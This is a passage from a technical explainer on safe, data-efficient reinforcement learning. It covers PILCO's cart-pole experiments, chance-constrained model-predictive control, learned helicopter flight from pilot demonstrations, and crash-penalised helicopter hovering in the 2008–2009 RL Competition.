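dEₜ/dθ = (∂Eₜ/∂μₜ)(dμₜ/dθ) + (∂Eₜ/∂Σₜ)(dΣₜ/dθ)

The derivatives of μₜ and Σₜ at each step follow from those of the previous step, back to the start of the trial. They give the policy gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the 305 parameters would affect the forecast cost. A standard optimisation routine uses this gradient to adjust the parameters until no small change lowers the cost further. When Deisenroth and colleagues wrote, methods that evaluated a policy by simulating random trials mostly did not use gradients and could adjust only a few tens of parameters.

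Each trial adds 25 data points. The computation for each forecast step grows with the square of the number of points, so Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximate Gaussian process after 300 points, or 12 trials.

### Seventeen seconds

Deisenroth and colleagues repeated the simulated experiment from eight random beginnings and tested each new policy from 20 slightly different starting states. A test succeeded if the tip of the pole stayed close to its target for the last half-second. After 15 to 20 seconds of data, or six to eight trials, about 95 per cent of the tests succeeded. Earlier methods that learned the same task from scratch needed at least ten times as much interaction.

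The real cart weighed 0.7 kilograms and its pendulum 0.325 kilograms, with the same 10-newton force limit as in the simulation. Friction and delays also differed from the simulation. PILCO learned the task without modification in 17.5 seconds, close to the simulated figure. Deisenroth and Rasmussen describe their results as typical, neither the best nor the worst they saw.

Deisenroth and colleagues then removed the model uncertainty by using only the mean of the same Gaussian process, which amounts to planning with the single best-fitting model. Learning succeeded in none of the runs, compared with 94.5 per cent for the full method. Random forces rarely bring the pole near upright, so the first model has to extrapolate, and its mean alone gives one arbitrary path. If that path ends far from the target, a small change to the policy hardly alters the cost, so the gradient vanishes. A forecast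 with a wide spread still assigns some probability to reaching the target, and the gradient shows how to increase it.

### Why the learner seeks uncertainty

The shape of the cost matters here as well. PILCO uses a saturating cost, which levels off at 1 far from the target:

c = 1 − exp(−d² / 2w²)

For the cart-pole, d is the distance in metres from the tip of the pole to its target, and the width w is 0.25 metres. At the start, the pole hangs down with its tip 1 metre from the target, and the cost is 0.9997. When the pole is horizontal, the cost is still 0.98.

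Suppose the tip could move only along a line, and the forecast puts it at a mean distance m from the target with a standard deviation s. The expected cost is then

E[c] = 1 − w/√(w² + s²) · exp(−m² / 2(w² + s²))

| Mean distance from the target | Expected cost with a spread of 0.1 m | Expected cost with a spread of 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| 0 m | 0.07 | 0.76 |

At a distance of 1 metre, the confident forecast is almost certain to miss the target. The vague one has a lower expected cost because it has a fair chance of landing near the target, and landing even farther away adds no penalty, since the cost cannot exceed 1. At the target, the vague forecast has the higher expected cost because any spread can only move the outcome away from the target.

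Differentiating the formula shows that any uncertainty raises the expected cost within 0.25 metres of the target. Farther away, the cost is lowest when s² = m² − w², which gives a spread of 0.97 metres at a distance of 1 metre. A learner that only minimises its expected cost therefore heads for poorly known states when it is far from the target and avoids them when it is close, without a separate rule for exploration. Data from visiting a region reduce the uncertainty there, so the learner has less reason to return.

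A squared-distance cost would have the opposite effect far from the target. Its expected value is m² + s², so a learner using it would avoid uncertain outcomes everywhere. At 1 metre, the expected cost would be 1.01 for the confident forecast and 2 for the vague one.

### Few trials are not safe trials

The saturating cost makes PILCO learn quickly, but it also removes any reason for caution at the start. A hanging pole already has a cost of 0.9997 out of a possible 1, so a failed attempt can barely raise it. Unless someone adds a term for collisions, slamming the cart into the end of its track has no higher cost per time step than standing still. The learner then favours states it has little data on, even if the cart might crash there.

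The cart-pole results give the seconds of data and the success rate, but these don't measure how roughly the machine was treated. Another experiment by Deisenroth and colleagues gives a better idea. In simulation, PILCO learned to keep a 34.5-kilogram robotic unicycle upright in about 20 trials and 30 seconds of data. The first five trials used random controls, and the unicycle quickly fell over in each. This is remarkably little data for reinforcement learning, but a real unicycle would have fallen at least five times.

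Changing the cost can make PILCO more cautious. Deisenroth and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned to move among obstacles with a cost that penalized collisions. It never hit an obstacle, even during training. Uncertainty near an obstacle raises the expected penalty, so the policy kept well away while the model was poor and came closer as it improved. Depending on the cost, the same uncertainty can instead draw the policy toward unfamiliar states.

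They also suggest adjusting the balance directly by adding κ times the standard deviation of the cost to the expected cost of each step. Because the computer minimises the total, a negative κ encourages exploration and a positive κ discourages it. A large enough gain elsewhere in the total can still outweigh either kind of penalty.

### A wall beside the track

Nothing can outweigh a constraint, because the planner rejects any plan that violates it. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control* (Kamthe and Deisenroth, 2018) combines PILCO's Gaussian process and moment matching with model-predictive control. The controller adds each observed change to the data before planning again.

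On an unrestricted track, this controller solved the swing-up in 90 per cent of runs after three three-second trials, the first of which used random pushes. PILCO needed two more trials. A version of the controller that ignored the model's variance learned the cart-pole just as quickly, although PILCO had failed completely when it ignored the variance. Replanning from each new measurement, with a model that includes the latest data, corrects many errors before they build up.

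The variance became important once Kamthe and Deisenroth put a wall on the track, 70 centimetres to the left of the target. Given the limited force, the pole could now swing up only from the right. They compared two ways of including the wall in the planner. One kept the cart's predicted mean position to the right of the wall. The other, a chance constraint, required at least a 95 per cent probability that the cart was to the right of the wall at each step. They ran PILCO with its saturating cost. They stopped a trial whenever the cart reached the wall.

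| Method | Trials that hit the wall |
|---|---|
| PILCO | 16 of 100 |
| Model-predictive control, constraint on the mean | 21 of 100 |
| Model-predictive control, chance constraint | 3 of 100 |

Constraining only the mean gave little protection because a plan whose mean just touches the wall has about an even chance of crossing it. The controller with this constraint did worse than PILCO and hit the wall so often that it failed to learn the task. The cautious controller's chance constraint keeps the mean at least 1.64 standard deviations from the wall, assuming a bell curve. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the planned position has to stay 33 centimetres away, and this margin shrinks as the model improves. The cautious controller was also the only one of the three that solved the task consistently, since a learner learns little about balancing from a trial that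 ends at the wall.

The comparison with PILCO is not quite even, because a collision penalty like the one used for the robot arm might have reduced PILCO's 16 violations. The drop from 21 violations to 3 between the two versions of the new controller is more informative, because they differ only in their use of the variance.

The cart still hit the wall three times in 100 trials. The 95 per cent safety level applies to each time step, and thirty independent steps at that level would give a 79 per cent chance of at least one collision. The actual rate was much lower because the cart spends most of its time well away from the wall. A double pendulum with a similar restriction had 11 violations in 100 trials under the same constraint.

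*Online Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also used a Gaussian process with replanning, on a track that extended 2 metres to either side of the centre. It reports only one constraint violation after the first episode when the model kept learning during the trial, and significantly more when it did not. Learning began with random forces in both studies, so the planner's constraint could not prevent violations during that initial stage.

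### Checking a policy before it runs

PILCO finishes its policy before the trial starts, which leaves time to inspect it. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, added such an inspection. From the forecast they calculate qₜ, the probability that the state at step t is safe, and multiply these values over the whole trial:

Q = q₁ q₂ … q_T

The computer then looks for a policy that maximises R + ξQ, where R is the expected reward and ξ is the weight given to safety. Before running the policy, it compares Q with a threshold such as 0.9. If Q is too low, it blocks the trial, raises ξ and searches again. If Q is well above the threshold, it runs the policy and lowers ξ, so the next search puts more emphasis on reward.

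Polymenakos and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to cross a junction without hitting another car. The second was to heat one room without overheating its neighbour, which shared the same air supply. In the third, a swimming robot had to move forward without bending its joints too far. They compared the method with a version of PILCO that had a fixed penalty for unsafe states in the car and swimmer tasks and no penalty in the room task.

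| Task | Violations with a weak penalty or none | Violations with a stronger fixed penalty | Violations with the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at a junction | 85% of trials | 4% | 6% |
| Two heated rooms | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Swimming robot | 74% | 3% | 10% |

A well-chosen fixed penalty was about as safe as the check, or safer, but choosing one is difficult. At the junction, doubling the stronger penalty raised collisions from 32 to 81 in 720 trials. In the rooms, the fixed penalty prevented every violation but left the temperatures about 30 per cent farther from their targets, whereas the checked policies did as well as plain PILCO. With its stronger penalty, the swimmer earned less than two-thirds of the reward that the checked version earned. The check's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right penalty by trial and error, which would mean more accidents on a real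 machine.

At the junction, the check also reduced the number of trials from a possible 720 to 526, and in one of the 48 learning runs no policy passed it. There were still 30 collisions, more than one for every two runs. A 10 per cent risk per trial is tolerable in a simulator, but few people would accept it for a car.

The guarantee is only as good as the model, so Polymenakos and colleagues call a policy safe "according to the current GP model". The estimate of Q can be too low or too high. Multiplying the probabilities of staying safe at each step treats the steps as independent, so a 1 per cent risk at each of 40 steps gives a Q of 0.67. This makes the check too strict if the same few unlucky runs account for the risk at every step. PILCO treats model error as fresh noise at each step, which can make the check too lenient. The first recordings again come from unchecked controls, and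 the swimmer's count of violations leaves out its ten random trials.

*SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as a software package. Its tests had no violations at the junction or in the rooms, and an average of 0.4 violations in up to 12 episodes for the swimmer, at a permitted risk of 20 per cent. The cart-and-pendulum tests cover only balancing from near upright, without safety constraints.

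### Faster learners since 2011

PILCO's 17.5 seconds was exceptional in 2011, but later methods have improved on it. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues, 2021) replaced moment matching with simulation. Its method, MC-PILCO, starts 400 simulated cart-poles, called particles, from slightly different states. At each step it draws every particle's next state at random from the Gaussian process's prediction and averages the particles' costs. The particles can split into groups, so the forecast can include both a pole that falls left and one that falls right.

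MC-PILCO can differentiate through the whole simulation even though it includes random draws. It draws a standard random number ε first, then calculates the next state as μ + Lε, where L comes from the predicted covariance. With ε held fixed, the next state depends smoothly on the policy, so the effect of a small policy change isn't lost among the random draws.

Earlier researchers had tried particles with disappointing results, partly because the optimisation got stuck in poor policies. To prevent this, Amadio and colleagues widened the cost function so that it still slopes noticeably far from the target. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off a quarter of the policy's weights during planning and is gradually phased out as planning converges. They tested the changes in 50 runs of three-second trials, on a cart-pole with the same masses, length and force limit as PILCO's. A trial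 succeeded if the cart stayed within 10 centimetres of the centre and the pole within 10 degrees of upright throughout the last second.

| Version of MC-PILCO | Success in trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide cost, no dropout | 6% | 54% | 72% | 82% |
| Wide cost and dropout | 14% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| Also with the form of the physical equations | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

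The last version had a similarity function built from terms in the equations of a cart-pole, such as the product of the squared angular velocity and the sine of the angle, but the masses and the length remained unknown. Every run of this version succeeded by the third trial, after 9 seconds. Amadio and colleagues report that MC-PILCO outperformed PILCO on the same simulated system. They also used a version of MC-PILCO on a real pendulum with a rotating pivot.

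These gains shorten the time during which an accident can happen, but the cart-pole experiments had no wall or track limit to violate. Particles would make such a limit easy to check, since the computer could count how many of the 400 cross it. But the count would share one of PILCO's faults. MC-PILCO draws fresh randomness for each particle at every step, so it treats an error that always points the same way as noise that mostly cancels.

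One remedy is to draw a complete function from the Gaussian process and use it for a whole simulated trial, so that the trial follows one plausible set of dynamics. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) develops an efficient way to draw such functions and applies it to PILCO's cart-pole, with starting states that are either almost fixed or highly random. Vignola and colleagues' safety test also relies on complete candidate models.

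## A helicopter learned from a pilot's flights

A cart-pole can start learning with random pushes because a failed trial does little damage. A helicopter needs useful data from its first flight, and it has to stay in the air while the computer collects them. Abbeel and Ng proposed taking these data from a human pilot's flights instead of from deliberate exploration, which the strongest theoretical guarantees of the time relied on.

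The best-known algorithm of that kind was E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, designed for problems with a finite number of states. E3 treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to predict the results accurately. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it computes two plans, using a model in which one extra state represents all the unknown ones. The first plan collects as much reward as possible within the known states, and the second maximises the chance of reaching an unknown state. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan earns nearly the best possible reward or the second has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state. Eventually E3 has no unknown states left, and the number of actions this takes grows only polynomially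 with the number of states, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it.

The second plan assigns all unknown states the same value, so a steep dive is worth as much as a slightly tilted hover. Kearns and Singh measure success by the average reward over a long run, which gives a learner time to make up for its "youthful mistakes", but a wrecked helicopter can't make up for a crash. E3 must also try each action in a state a certain number of times before the state counts as known, and this number grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Doubling the number of states therefore requires 16 times as many tries in each, including the states in which the helicopter is falling.

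### A teacher in place of exploration

Abbeel and Ng use a teacher's recorded flights instead of an exploration plan. The computer fits a model to the flights, uses it to plan a policy, tests that policy, and repeats the loop. The teacher and each new policy perform the task several times, and the computer averages each one's scores, where a trial's score is the sum of its rewards. Learning stops once a policy's average is at most α/2 below the teacher's, where α is the shortfall from the teacher's score that the user will accept.

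Each flight is an attempt to do the task as well as the current model allows, and none is flown to gather information. The model improves when an attempt fails. Abbeel and Ng compare this with a common engineering practice. When a controller works in a simulator but fails on the real machine, the engineer adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the failure.

A demonstration can also save a lot of searching. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post on Abbeel and Ng's work, points out that a novice may be able to memorise a long sequence of actions after seeing it once. The experience needed to find the sequence by chance grows exponentially with its length. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences.

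### Why the failures come to an end

Abbeel and Ng's theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and also machines that obey

xₜ₊₁ = A φ(xₜ) + B uₜ + wₜ

where x is the state, u the control and w random noise. The function φ is known and may be nonlinear, while A and B are tables of unknown numbers. The dynamics only have to be linear in these unknown numbers, so the equation can describe quite complicated motion.

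Given enough demonstrations and enough test flights of each policy, the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds with a policy whose expected score is at most α below the teacher's. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. In the finite case, the limit on rounds grows polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, the length of a trial, the largest reward, and the numbers of states and actions. In the linear case, the dimensions of the state and control and the size of the entries in A and B replace the numbers of states and actions.

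The proof compares the model's predicted scores with actual scores. Suppose the teacher's true score is 100 and α is 8. With enough demonstrations, the model's prediction for the teacher is within 1 point of the true score, so it is at least 99. The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy, and it finds a policy within 1 point of the best predicted score, so the new policy's predicted score is at least 98. Suppose the new policy fails the test, with a measured average more than 4 points below the teacher's. Even if both measured averages are off by half a point, the new policy's true score is below 97, so the model has overestimated it by more than 1 point.

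Such an error has to come from states and controls that the model predicts badly. The proof relies on a result called the simulation lemma:

|true score − predicted score| ≤ H² ε R + η H R

Here H is the number of steps in a trial and R is the largest reward per step. The number ε limits the error in the predicted probabilities for well-modelled pairs of state and control, and η is the probability that a trial includes any other pair. If ε is small enough to account for only half a point of the error, η has to account for the rest. With 200 steps worth up to 1 point each, every trial of the failed policy has at least a 1 in 400 chance of visiting a badly modelled pair. Each visit adds data about that pair, and the model predicts a pair well after a limited number of visits. If the algorithm kept failing, it would eventually model every pair well enough that it could not fail again.

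The linear case needs an additional argument, because the later flights could worsen a model that predicted the teacher's flights well. Abbeel and Ng allow for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the states and controls in all the later data. After the demonstrations, any setting of A and B that mispredicts the teacher's flights fits the data much worse than the true setting. The probability that later data ever close this gap in fit falls exponentially with the size of the gap.

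The guaranteed number of rounds is far too large to be useful in practice. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten-step trials, rewards of at most 1 per step, an α of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula allows about 8 trillion rounds, and the number of demonstrations they prove sufficient is about 17 trillion. The theorem explains why the procedure should work, but it can't be used to estimate how many flights a helicopter will need.

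### A bound on failures, not on damage

The theorem limits how many policies fail but not how badly they fail. Rewards lie between zero and R, so a crash counts only as a trial with a low score, and the next trial is assumed to start with an undamaged helicopter.

Even the final policy may crash. In the example where the teacher scores 100 and α is 8, the stopping threshold is 96. A policy that crashes immediately in 3 flights out of 100 but otherwise matches the teacher averages 97, which is above the threshold. A user could penalize crashes more heavily relative to ordinary errors, but this increases the range of rewards R, and the bound on the number of rounds grows roughly with the cube of R. A range ten times larger would allow about a thousand times as many failed rounds.

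The algorithm also does nothing to keep a policy close to the demonstrations. The planner uses a single best-fitting model and ignores that model's uncertainty. Unlike E3, it isn't designed to seek out unfamiliar states, but it will enter them whenever the model wrongly predicts a high score there. Abbeel and Ng expect policies designed to perform the task to be gentler than exploratory ones. They report that none of the many dozens they flew deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth, as the human pilot had done before their first crash. This is encouraging, but they don't give the total number of crashes, and the phrase "our first crash" suggests there was more than one.

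### What protected the aircraft

Precautions outside the theorem protected the helicopter in the real flights. Abbeel and colleagues built their radio link so that the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter. Letting go returned control to the pilot's sticks. This works if the pilot reacts in time and the helicopter is high enough to recover, and it requires an expert at every test. It could not have prevented the first crash, because a human was already flying.

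Simulation removes some bad policies before they reach the aircraft. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues (2004) worked with a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter 3.6 metres long that cost about $70,000. They first compared their model's forecasts with flight data not used to fit it. They were concerned that errors might be correlated over time, which would make the real motion vary much more than the model predicted, so they checked over various lengths of time that the helicopter rarely strayed outside the predicted range. PILCO's forecasts can also understate variation for this reason. An earlier controller for the same helicopter, designed by a different method, had flown in simulation but not in reality.

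Ng and colleagues' simulator also penalized policies for leaving the region that the pilot's data covered. The model made each prediction by fitting a line to the recordings, giving more weight to those near the current state and control. Where the recordings no longer determined a unique line, the simulator declared a crash, ended the flight and subtracted 50,000 from the score. E3 also represents everything unknown with a single outcome, but its exploration plan rewards reaching that outcome. The simulator's penalty is a crude form of pessimism because it applies only where the line can't be determined, not where the data are merely sparse.

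The reward affected how roughly the helicopter flew. A controller that follows a moving target always lags slightly behind it. If the reward penalised this lag, the controller might fly more aggressively to catch up, even though the helicopter was already on the right path. Ng and colleagues instead penalised the distance from the nearest part of the path and separately rewarded progress along it.

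### Hovering and competition manoeuvres

Bagnell and Schneider (2001) had already achieved sustained hovering with a learned controller. They tested candidate controllers on many plausible models of the helicopter and chose one that worked well across them. This reduces the risk of choosing a controller that succeeds only because of an error in one model. The pessimistic approach of Vignola and colleagues is stricter because it requires a policy to be safe in every candidate model. According to Ng and colleagues, Bagnell and Schneider's learned controller operated only the cyclic controls, which tilt the aircraft forwards or sideways.

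Ng and colleagues' controller operated all four controls. A human pilot flew the helicopter for several minutes, and the computer fitted a model of its dynamics to 339 seconds of this flight and tested it on another 140 seconds. It then searched for a good policy by scoring each candidate on 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. Ordinary simulation failed to produce any reasonable controller, because each evaluation used new random numbers, which changed the scores. The successful method, PEGASUS, drew the random numbers once and used them for every candidate, so any difference in score came from a difference in policy.

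The resulting policy kept the helicopter stable on its first real flight, and flew more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. After retraining, it also flew three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a model-helicopter competition. In one, the helicopter flew backwards around a vertical triangle and stopped to turn on the spot. In another, it circled with its nose towards the centre.

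Also in 2004, Ng and other colleagues made a helicopter hover upside down for a sustained period. Their model had the linear form that Abbeel and Ng's theorem covers. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) added a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter circles with its nose or its tail towards the centre.

### Aerobatics from about ten demonstrations

In their 2010 work on helicopter aerobatics, Abbeel and colleagues first built a rough model for all the manoeuvres from 20 minutes of piloted flight. This still required some exploration, but the human pilot did it, moving each stick abruptly to reveal the helicopter's response in less time.

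The pilot then demonstrated each new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers usually kept the best five or so. They treated each demonstration as an imperfect copy of one intended flight, stretched or compressed in time. The computer alternated between lining up the demonstrations and estimating the intended flight, which also had to fit the model of the dynamics. Averaging the recorded positions would not have worked, because the demonstrations ran at different speeds and the average of several possible flights may be impossible to fly.

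The aligned demonstrations helped to correct the model too. During some manoeuvres, the rough model's predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity, partly because it left out the air that the rotor stirs up. The computer therefore fitted a separate model for each moment t of the manoeuvre. It gave a recording from moment t′ the weight

W = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

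with σ between one and two seconds. How far the helicopter has got in the manoeuvre then partly makes up for the missing measurements of the air, which behaves similarly each time the helicopter repeats the same movements.

The helicopters flew flips, rolls, loops, tic-tocs and two complete airshows. In a tic-toc, the helicopter hangs tail-down and swings like an inverted clock pendulum. The team had repeatedly failed to fly one along a hand-designed path, but the path learned from demonstrations worked on the first attempt. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. In sideways rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the team's earlier controller.

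Refitting the model with data from the helicopter's own flights improved the results further. In one of the airshows, its typical distance from the intended path fell from 3.29 metres on the first attempt to 1.75 metres after refitting. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Abbeel and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that any setting of their model's parameters is exactly right, as the theorem requires, so the evidence that the procedure works on a helicopter comes from the flights rather than the proof.

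### Landing without an engine

A helicopter can land after an engine failure by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent. Near the ground, the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the fall. Large control movements on the way down can slow the rotor so much that the helicopter becomes uncontrollable, so experimenting then is dangerous.

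Abbeel and colleagues avoided most of this danger by choosing a model whose equations were largely the same with and without engine power. The pilot made large control movements only in powered flight. He also flew ten minutes of autorotations with small, gentle movements, and the computer combined the two sets of data.

The researchers slowed down the pilot's best landing demonstration rather than have the computer copy it exactly. The pilot could judge height better than the computer and preferred to come in fast, converting forward speed into rotor speed at the right moment. The computer could measure rotor speed better and did not need as much forward speed in reserve.

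The computer completed 25 autorotation landings without damage. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. Abbeel and colleagues describe their controllers as nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres. They give no formal guarantee for a helicopter whose mass, engine or other properties change.

### Where no pilot has flown

Demonstrations cannot show what to do in states that no pilot visited. A skilled pilot avoids the situations from which recovery is hardest, so expert flights contain little data about them. Abbeel and Ng note that poor demonstrations can also be enough for their theorem, provided they visit the states that a good policy needs. The computer may therefore learn things from a clumsy flight with a successful recovery that it could not learn from a perfect flight.

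Some gaps remain because even an expert could not fill them safely. The ground changes the airflow around a low-flying helicopter, but a pilot cannot safely make large control movements at that height. Abbeel and colleagues found this effect difficult to model accurately and settled for a correction to the predicted height, which was good enough for landing.

A controller can cope with some unfamiliar states by planning during the flight. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. The model-predictive controller managed this, and Abbeel and colleagues say their precomputed controller could not have. But the new plan still relied on the model, and a large enough disturbance would push the helicopter into states where the model is inaccurate.

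Knowledge of the machine can extend a demonstration further. In a manoeuvre called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly about its own vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only the flips. The spin made the motion too nonlinear for the usual method, so the researchers used their understanding of the rotor to design a controller that steered the disc swept by its blades, whichever way the nose pointed. The helicopter could then flip as before while spinning at 320 degrees per second.

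Data from the learner's own flights also help, but the teacher is still needed. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) examines the case in which no available model is exactly right. Its method, DAgger, repeatedly refits the model with data from the states the learned policy visits. On a simulated helicopter, the learned policy eventually flew better than the expert policy. Another method in the comparison performed worse because it lacked expert demonstrations after the first round. An imperfect model that improves in one region may get worse in another, so continued demonstrations can keep it accurate where the expert flies.

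Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also stops once it comes close to the teacher's score, even if a much better policy exists. E3 guarantees nearly the best possible performance but has to explore to find it. A learner with only a weak controller or no demonstration can't just copy a teacher, so it needs another way to limit the danger of exploring.

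## A simulated helicopter hover in which crashes are counted

Unlike Abbeel and colleagues, entrants in the helicopter event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition had no expert pilot to supply the first flights. They had to write programs that would learn to hover unfamiliar simulated helicopters, and the penalty for a crash was so large that a single crash could decide the result. The competition had six events and ran from November 2007 to July 2008. According to Whiteson, Tanner and White's *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2010), the organisers redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods.

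### The hover task

The simulator's dynamics came from recorded flights of a real helicopter, an XCell Tempest. The simulated helicopter has the usual twelve state variables and four controls, and the program sets the controls ten times a second. An episode starts at the target position and lasts ten minutes, or 6,000 control steps, unless the helicopter crashes first. A crash means any of the following:

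- a speed above 5 metres per second along any axis
- a position more than 20 metres from the target
- a rotation faster than two turns per second about any axis
- an orientation more than 30 degrees from the target orientation.

The reward at each control step is minus the sum of the squared errors in the state. A helicopter that hovers one metre from the target, with no other error, therefore loses 1 point per step and 6,000 points per episode. After a crash, the program loses the largest possible amount for every remaining step. A program that crashes at the start loses about 10 million points, whereas a good policy loses a few hundred in a whole episode.

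Crashes affected the score only through this penalty, which shrinks as the episode goes on. A crash with one minute left is penalized about a tenth as much as one at the start, although it would do as much damage to a real helicopter. The next episode also begins with an intact helicopter.

The test helicopters differed only in the wind. Each had a constant wind of up to 5 metres per second along each of two horizontal axes, which changed how it responded to the controls. Entrants received ten example helicopters for practice, but the organisers did not tell them how the helicopters differed. The programs then flew 15 test runs, each with a new wind. Each run had 1,000 episodes, or almost a week of simulated flight. Every episode counted towards the score, including those a program used for learning.

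The organisers also supplied a baseline policy that never crashed but hovered poorly. This made exploration much safer than on a helicopter with no known working controller.

### Ten policies evolved in advance

Koppejan and Whiteson won the 2008 event with neural networks trained by an evolutionary method. Each network calculated the four controls from nine measurements of the state. The method scored each network by flying it for one episode, made randomly altered copies of the better networks, and discarded the worse ones. Starting from a network that reproduced the baseline policy made the search much faster.

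Finding a good policy this way took tens of thousands of episodes, many of them poor and some ending in crashes. Koppejan and Whiteson therefore evolved one policy for each of the ten practice helicopters before the competition. On each test helicopter, their program flew each policy for one episode and used the best for the remaining 990. The program never crashed, and only one of the other five entries that finished also avoided crashing. Every rival lost at least a hundred times as many points as their program did.

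One of those rivals, from the Complutense University of Madrid, evolved its networks during the test flights. It allowed only very small changes to the baseline policy, and it did as well as the winner for about the first third of testing. But it crashed three times in 15,000 episodes and finished fourth.

After the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson developed a program that learned a model of each test helicopter. It predicts the change in each velocity with a linear equation. For the downward velocity v, the equation is

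vₜ₊₁ − vₜ = C vₜ + K aₜ + g + D + noise

where a is the thrust control, g is the effect of gravity along the helicopter's own vertical axis, and C, K and D are numbers to be fitted. The equations contain no term for wind. As long as the helicopter stays near its target and faces the same way, however, a steady wind pushes it with a constant force, which the fitted constants D absorb.

The program flew a safe policy for one episode, fitted the model and evolved a new policy in that model. Noise in the recordings from a single episode sometimes led to a bad model. Refitting after every episode solved this within a few episodes. Across 100 test helicopters, this version lost fewer points than the competition winner.

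According to a later account, these methods need 30 to 60 minutes of flight, or about 10 minutes if they start with a good policy. A later learner reached a hover after about 5 seconds of flight. Koppejan and Whiteson's figures exclude practice flights in the simulator, where 10,000 full episodes would amount to 69 days of flight.

### One crash in the 2009 competition

In 2009 the organisers made the wind vary over time as a sine wave. The constants D could no longer account for the wind, so policies evolved in the learned model hovered less accurately. Trying out ready-made policies had also become dangerous. In Koppejan and Whiteson's tests on the practice helicopters, about one run in ten included a crash.

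Their program combined the two approaches by trying the two most reliable ready-made policies and three policies evolved in the learned model, then using whichever did best. As a safeguard, a fallback policy took over for the rest of the episode if the position, velocity or angular velocity along any axis went beyond 0.5 (in metres, metres per second or radians per second).

Their program performed best in 19 of the 20 test runs. In the last run, it crashed in the third episode while trying a policy evolved in the model. The updated program from Madrid lost 85 per cent more points than theirs over the first 19 runs, but won because it never crashed.

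The safeguard had detected the danger and switched policies, but the fallback could not stabilise the helicopter. Koppejan and Whiteson had evolved this fallback policy to hover well in still air, and it had never crashed in their tests. With it as the fallback, the helicopter crashed in about 1 per cent of runs. When they replaced it with the organisers' baseline policy, there were no crashes in 300 further runs. At the original crash rate, the chance of that would be about 5 per cent, so the improvement is probably real. A fallback policy has to recover from bad states, and a policy that rarely enters them may be poor at this.

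Koppejan and Whiteson also built a harder version of the task, in which twelve parameters of the dynamics varied between helicopters, typically by 30 per cent. No single policy was safe on all the helicopters, so even the first flight to collect data could end in a crash. They reduced the risk by evolving a starting policy on many randomly drawn helicopters and averaging each candidate's scores over several of them. This method requires knowing how the helicopters vary, which the competition's entrants did not know.

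### A store of familiar states

The Madrid program limited the size of its changes to the baseline policy but did not check whether the helicopter was entering unfamiliar states. García and Fernández (2014) added such a check in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), stores cases, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the future reward.

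A state counts as known if it is within a threshold distance θ of the nearest stored state. If so, the learner takes the action stored with that state; otherwise, the baseline policy chooses the action. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states under the baseline policy.

Learning begins with an empty store, so the baseline policy flies the helicopter at first. Each time the baseline policy acts in an unknown state, the computer adds the state and the action to the store. As the store fills, the learner does more of the flying, and the baseline policy takes control only when the helicopter enters an unknown state.

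A simpler procedure records everything the baseline policy does and then copies it. After 100 episodes it had stored 600,000 cases, but the copy still crashed continually. Each of the copy's actions differed slightly from the baseline policy's, and these errors added up until the helicopter was far from every recorded state. PI-SRL needed fewer than 50,000 cases and its copy did not crash, because it collected the cases while the copy was flying and so covered the states that the copy's errors led to. DAgger collects data from the learned policy's own runs for much the same reason.

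In the second stage, the learner tries to improve on the baseline policy. In known states, it adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each stored action. In unknown states, the baseline policy still takes over until the helicopter returns to a known state.

The computer changes the store only after an episode that scored within 5 per cent of the best so far, or better. It then calculates for each step

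δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated future rewards before and after the step, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, the altered action turned out better than expected and replaces the stored one. The computer also adds the unknown states visited in that episode, so the known region grows. When the store is full, it deletes the cases used least often.

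### How much risk to take

García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. When it is zero, the learner never tries anything new, and when it is high, the learner often leaves the known region. They recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great.

They tested five values on the 2009 version of the hover task, with ten runs of 5,000 episodes for each:

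| Risk parameter σ | Crashes | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no better than the copied baseline |
| 0.00009 | none | weak |
| 0.0009 | none | average loss of about 36,000 points per episode |
| 0.009 | a few | average loss of about 15,000 points per episode |
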